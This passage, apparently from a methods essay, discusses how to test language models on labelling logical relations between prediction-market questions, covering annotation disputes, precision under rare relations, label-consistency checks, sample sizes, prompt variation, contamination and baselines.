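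Written guidelines can settle some of these disagreements in advance. Under the guidelines in *Know Your Limits*, "must disclose" entails "may disclose". An annotator who takes "may" to mean that disclosure is optional would disagree.

If two annotators still disagree about a pair after discussing it, the pair should go into a disputed class whose results are reported separately. This class could be large. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), expert forecasters rejected 12 of 149 AI-written questions (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. If flaws were independent, about 16% of pairs of such questions would contain at least one flawed question.

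Capponi and colleagues also suggest using blinded annotation to measure how many proposed relations are semantically correct, although they consider price histories a more direct test of whether a relation matters to traders.

### Using resolved questions as a check

A single case in which question A correctly resolved YES and question B correctly resolved NO shows that A doesn't imply B. The dataset in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) would make such cases easy to look for, because it links the text of Polymarket questions to their trades and final resolutions.

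A lack of counterexamples proves much less. A pair can refute an implication only if A resolves YES, and most questions don't. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, 29% of 1,499 questions resolved YES. *Hindcast* (2026), a test of forecasting models on Polymarket questions, had to balance its outcomes because most of the exchange's questions resolve NO. Even when A resolves YES, a rare exception usually won't have happened. If the forbidden outcome has a 0.2% chance in each of many independent pairs, we would need 1,497 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

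Errors in the recorded resolutions can also make a real implication look false. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents resolve their questions, and an expert who checked 100 of them found two wrong YES-or-NO answers and two questions that the agents should have voided. Suppose each recorded answer has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. Among 1,000 pairs with a real implication in which both questions truly resolved the same way, about 20 would then look like counterexamples. Checking both questions in those 20 pairs would be worthwhile, since it would take only about nine hours at the expert's average of 13 minutes per question.

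### Scoring a small example

These are invented results for 200 pairs. Each row shows how the model labelled the pairs with a particular true relation:

| True relation | Model: implies | Model: implied by | Model: exclusive | Model: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implies | 34 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 40 |
| Implied by | 5 | 32 | 0 | 3 | 40 |
| Exclusive | 0 | 0 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| None | 6 | 4 | 2 | 88 | 100 |

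The model was right in 172 of 200 cases, or 86%, but its recall, precision and rates of specific errors are more useful. It found 34 of the 40 pairs in which A implies B, a recall of 85%. Of its 45 "implies" answers, 34 were right, a precision of 76%. It reversed 8 of the 80 implications (10%) and reported a relation in 12 of the 100 unrelated pairs (12%).

Precision would be much lower on an exchange, where relations are rarer. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 real pairs have a relation, in the same proportions as in the test. With the same error rates, the model would answer "implies" for 633 pairs. Of these, 34 would be correct, 5 would be reversed implications and 594 would be unrelated, so its precision would be about 5%.

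Even that figure is uncertain, because it depends mostly on the six unrelated pairs that the model called "implies". *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends against the usual normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. One alternative it describes is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities. For 6 errors in 100, that interval runs from 2.2% to 12.6%, so the precision on the exchange could be from about 3% to 13%. To narrow the range, the test needs many more unrelated pairs, sampled at random from real ones, because pairs chosen to look related would make the model's precision seem lower than it is.

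A single score can take account of how much each mistake costs. Let a false relation cost 1 and a missed relation cost m. A reversal costs m + 1, because it misses the true relation and reports a false one. Among the 10,000 real pairs, the model would miss 8 relations, reverse 8 and report 1,188 false ones, so its total cost would be

8m + 8(m + 1) + 1,188 = 16m + 1,196

A program that always answered "no relation" would miss all 100 relations, for a total penalty of 100m. The model does better only if m, the penalty for a missed relation, is more than 14.2 times the penalty for a false one. That might be true for a trader looking for a few profitable pairs, but probably not for somebody who has to investigate every reported relation.

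Tests should report a separate false-alarm rate for the model's verdicts on consistency, meaning the share of compatible forecasts that it calls inconsistent. They should split this rate by related and unrelated pairs of questions, because a model that knows the rules well may still invent relations.

### Checks that need no answer key

Relation labels have a logic of their own, so a program can find some mistakes without knowing the right answers. Researchers could therefore run these checks on thousands of real pairs that nobody has labelled:

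- **Swapped order.** If the model says that A implies B, it should say that B is implied by A when the questions appear in the opposite order. The other five labels should stay the same.
- **Contraposition.** If A implies B, then "not B" implies "not A". Negating both questions also turns an exclusive pair into an exhaustive one. The negated question must resolve YES in every case where the original doesn't, including when the original is void.
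- **Transitivity.** If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.

Transitivity is a special case of a more general check on three yes-or-no questions, which have eight joint outcomes. The program deletes every outcome that contains a pair of answers the model labeled impossible. Each pair the model labeled possible must appear in at least one remaining outcome.

Suppose a model says that A implies B, that B implies C, and that A and C are unrelated. The first label deletes every outcome with A YES and B NO, and the second deletes every outcome with B YES and C NO. Four outcomes remain:

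| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| YES | YES | YES |
| NO | YES | YES |
| NO | NO | YES |
| NO | NO | NO |

None of them has A as YES and C as NO, although the model labeled that combination possible. At least one of its three labels must therefore be wrong.

Gebele and Matthes report that the equivalent markets they found form fully connected groups, as transitivity requires. But logically consistent labels can still be wrong. A model that always answers "no relation" passes the transitivity and swapped-order checks and can also pass the contraposition check, so passing them means little unless we also know the model's recall.

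### How many items are enough?

If a model has an error rate of p, its chance of getting n independent items right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 items, this is 5.8%, as in the earlier audit by Yuan and colleagues. They also give a combined figure of 1.98% for all 150 audited sets, which assumes that the three types of set are equally common. Even if they are, an average error rate of 1.98% could mean nearly 6% for one type and zero for the other two.

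Testing several relations at once takes more items, since each one is another chance for a weak model to get a perfect score by luck. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes a standard correction, which divides the 5% by the number of categories. For seven relations, it gives the last column of this table:

| Error rate to rule out | Perfect items needed for one relation | Perfect items needed for each of seven relations |
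|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 97 |
| 2% | 149 | 245 |
| 1% | 299 | 492 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,940 |

Ruling out a 2% error rate for all seven relations would therefore take 1,715 items. A smaller first study could cover only implications in both directions and unrelated pairs.

These numbers apply only to a model that makes no errors. With one error, ruling out a 2% error rate for a single relation takes 236 items instead of 149. Comparing two models takes even more items. If the models answered separate sets, each would need about 430 items for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 10%. Giving both models the same items usually reduces that number.

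*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the same formula to false alarms in detecting AI-written text. It warns that items that share an author or a prompt may not be independent. Fifty questions that differ only in the candidate's name, for example, test little more than one question does. The paper also warns that researchers must fix the number of items before they see the results. A model with a 2% error rate has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 149 items, but if the researchers start again with a new set after each failure, that chance rises to 22% within five attempts.

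### Repeated runs and different wordings

Each item should be run several times, because one confident answer may not show how much the answers vary. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) describes cases in which a model clearly preferred one answer in every run, but the preferred answer changed between runs. According to the International Network's guidance, answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness.

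Running a 50-item test ten times does not produce 500 independent items. More runs give a better estimate of accuracy on those 50 items, but only more items can cover what the test leaves out, as Jev's opposite results on two versions of one task showed. NIST's report AI 800-3, a study of 22 models on three benchmarks, distinguishes between a model's accuracy on a fixed test and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST recommends statistical models that can estimate the second kind of accuracy and the difficulty of each item.

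Tests should run each prompt more than once and also vary its wording. Bosse and colleagues used three copies of the same model to resolve questions, two with the same prompt and one with a different one. The two with the same prompt disagreed on 70 questions, but each disagreed with the third on 100 to 102. Repeating one prompt would therefore have missed some of the variation.

*SCHEDBench* (2026) offers a useful way to judge the effect of wording. It gives models the same scheduling problems in plain and themed versions, then compares the change in their results with the usual difference between runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median change was 3.2 percentage points, while the median difference between runs was 5.6 points. Without the comparison between runs, the 3.2-point change could easily be mistaken for an effect of the theme.

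For the relation task, the wordings should include versions with the questions swapped and both "Can this happen?" and "Is this impossible?", because the choice of negation greatly affected some models in the earlier tests. Researchers also have to decide whether to give every model the same prompt. According to the International Network's guidance, a prompt that suits one model can understate what another can do. A reasonable compromise is to report one result with a shared prompt and another with the best prompt found for each model.

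Researchers should choose those prompts using items that are not in the final test. The guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test, but adds that absolute numbers matter more than percentages. If the final set needs 299 items and makes up a quarter of the total, researchers would have to write 1,196. Tuning relation prompts probably takes far fewer than the remaining 897 items, so most of the items could go into the final set. Both versions of a minimal pair must stay in the same set, or tuning on one could reveal the answer to the other.

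### Memorised questions and simple baselines

In the forecasting tasks, a model whose training data includes the result can give coherent probabilities of 0% and 100% without forecasting. Yuan and colleagues avoided this by testing their fine-tuned model on questions published after the original model was released. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Newer models may have been trained on the text of those questions, but not on most of the answers.

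In the relation task, the outcome hardly matters, but a model may remember a published label or a standard example. Keeping the items private and turning off web access both help. A researcher can also change a detail of a well-known question so that the remembered answer becomes wrong, as Malek and colleagues did with puzzles.

Language models should be compared with several simple baselines on the same test. Always answering "no relation" scores 50% in the confusion table above and would score 99% on the 10,000 real pairs, so accuracy alone can't show that a model is useful. A second baseline could label pairs by how similar their titles are. It may find related questions quite well, but it can't distinguish "implies" from "implied by" because similarity is the same in both directions. A third could be a short program that extracts thresholds and dates and compares them. If it does as well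 as a language model on nested margins, those items mostly test arithmetic, and the harder items about sources and void rules should get more weight.

People who didn't help write the answer key should also take the test, under the same conditions as the models. They need each question's full criteria and enough time to read them. If they saw only the question titles, their scores would be too low, which would make the models look better than they are.
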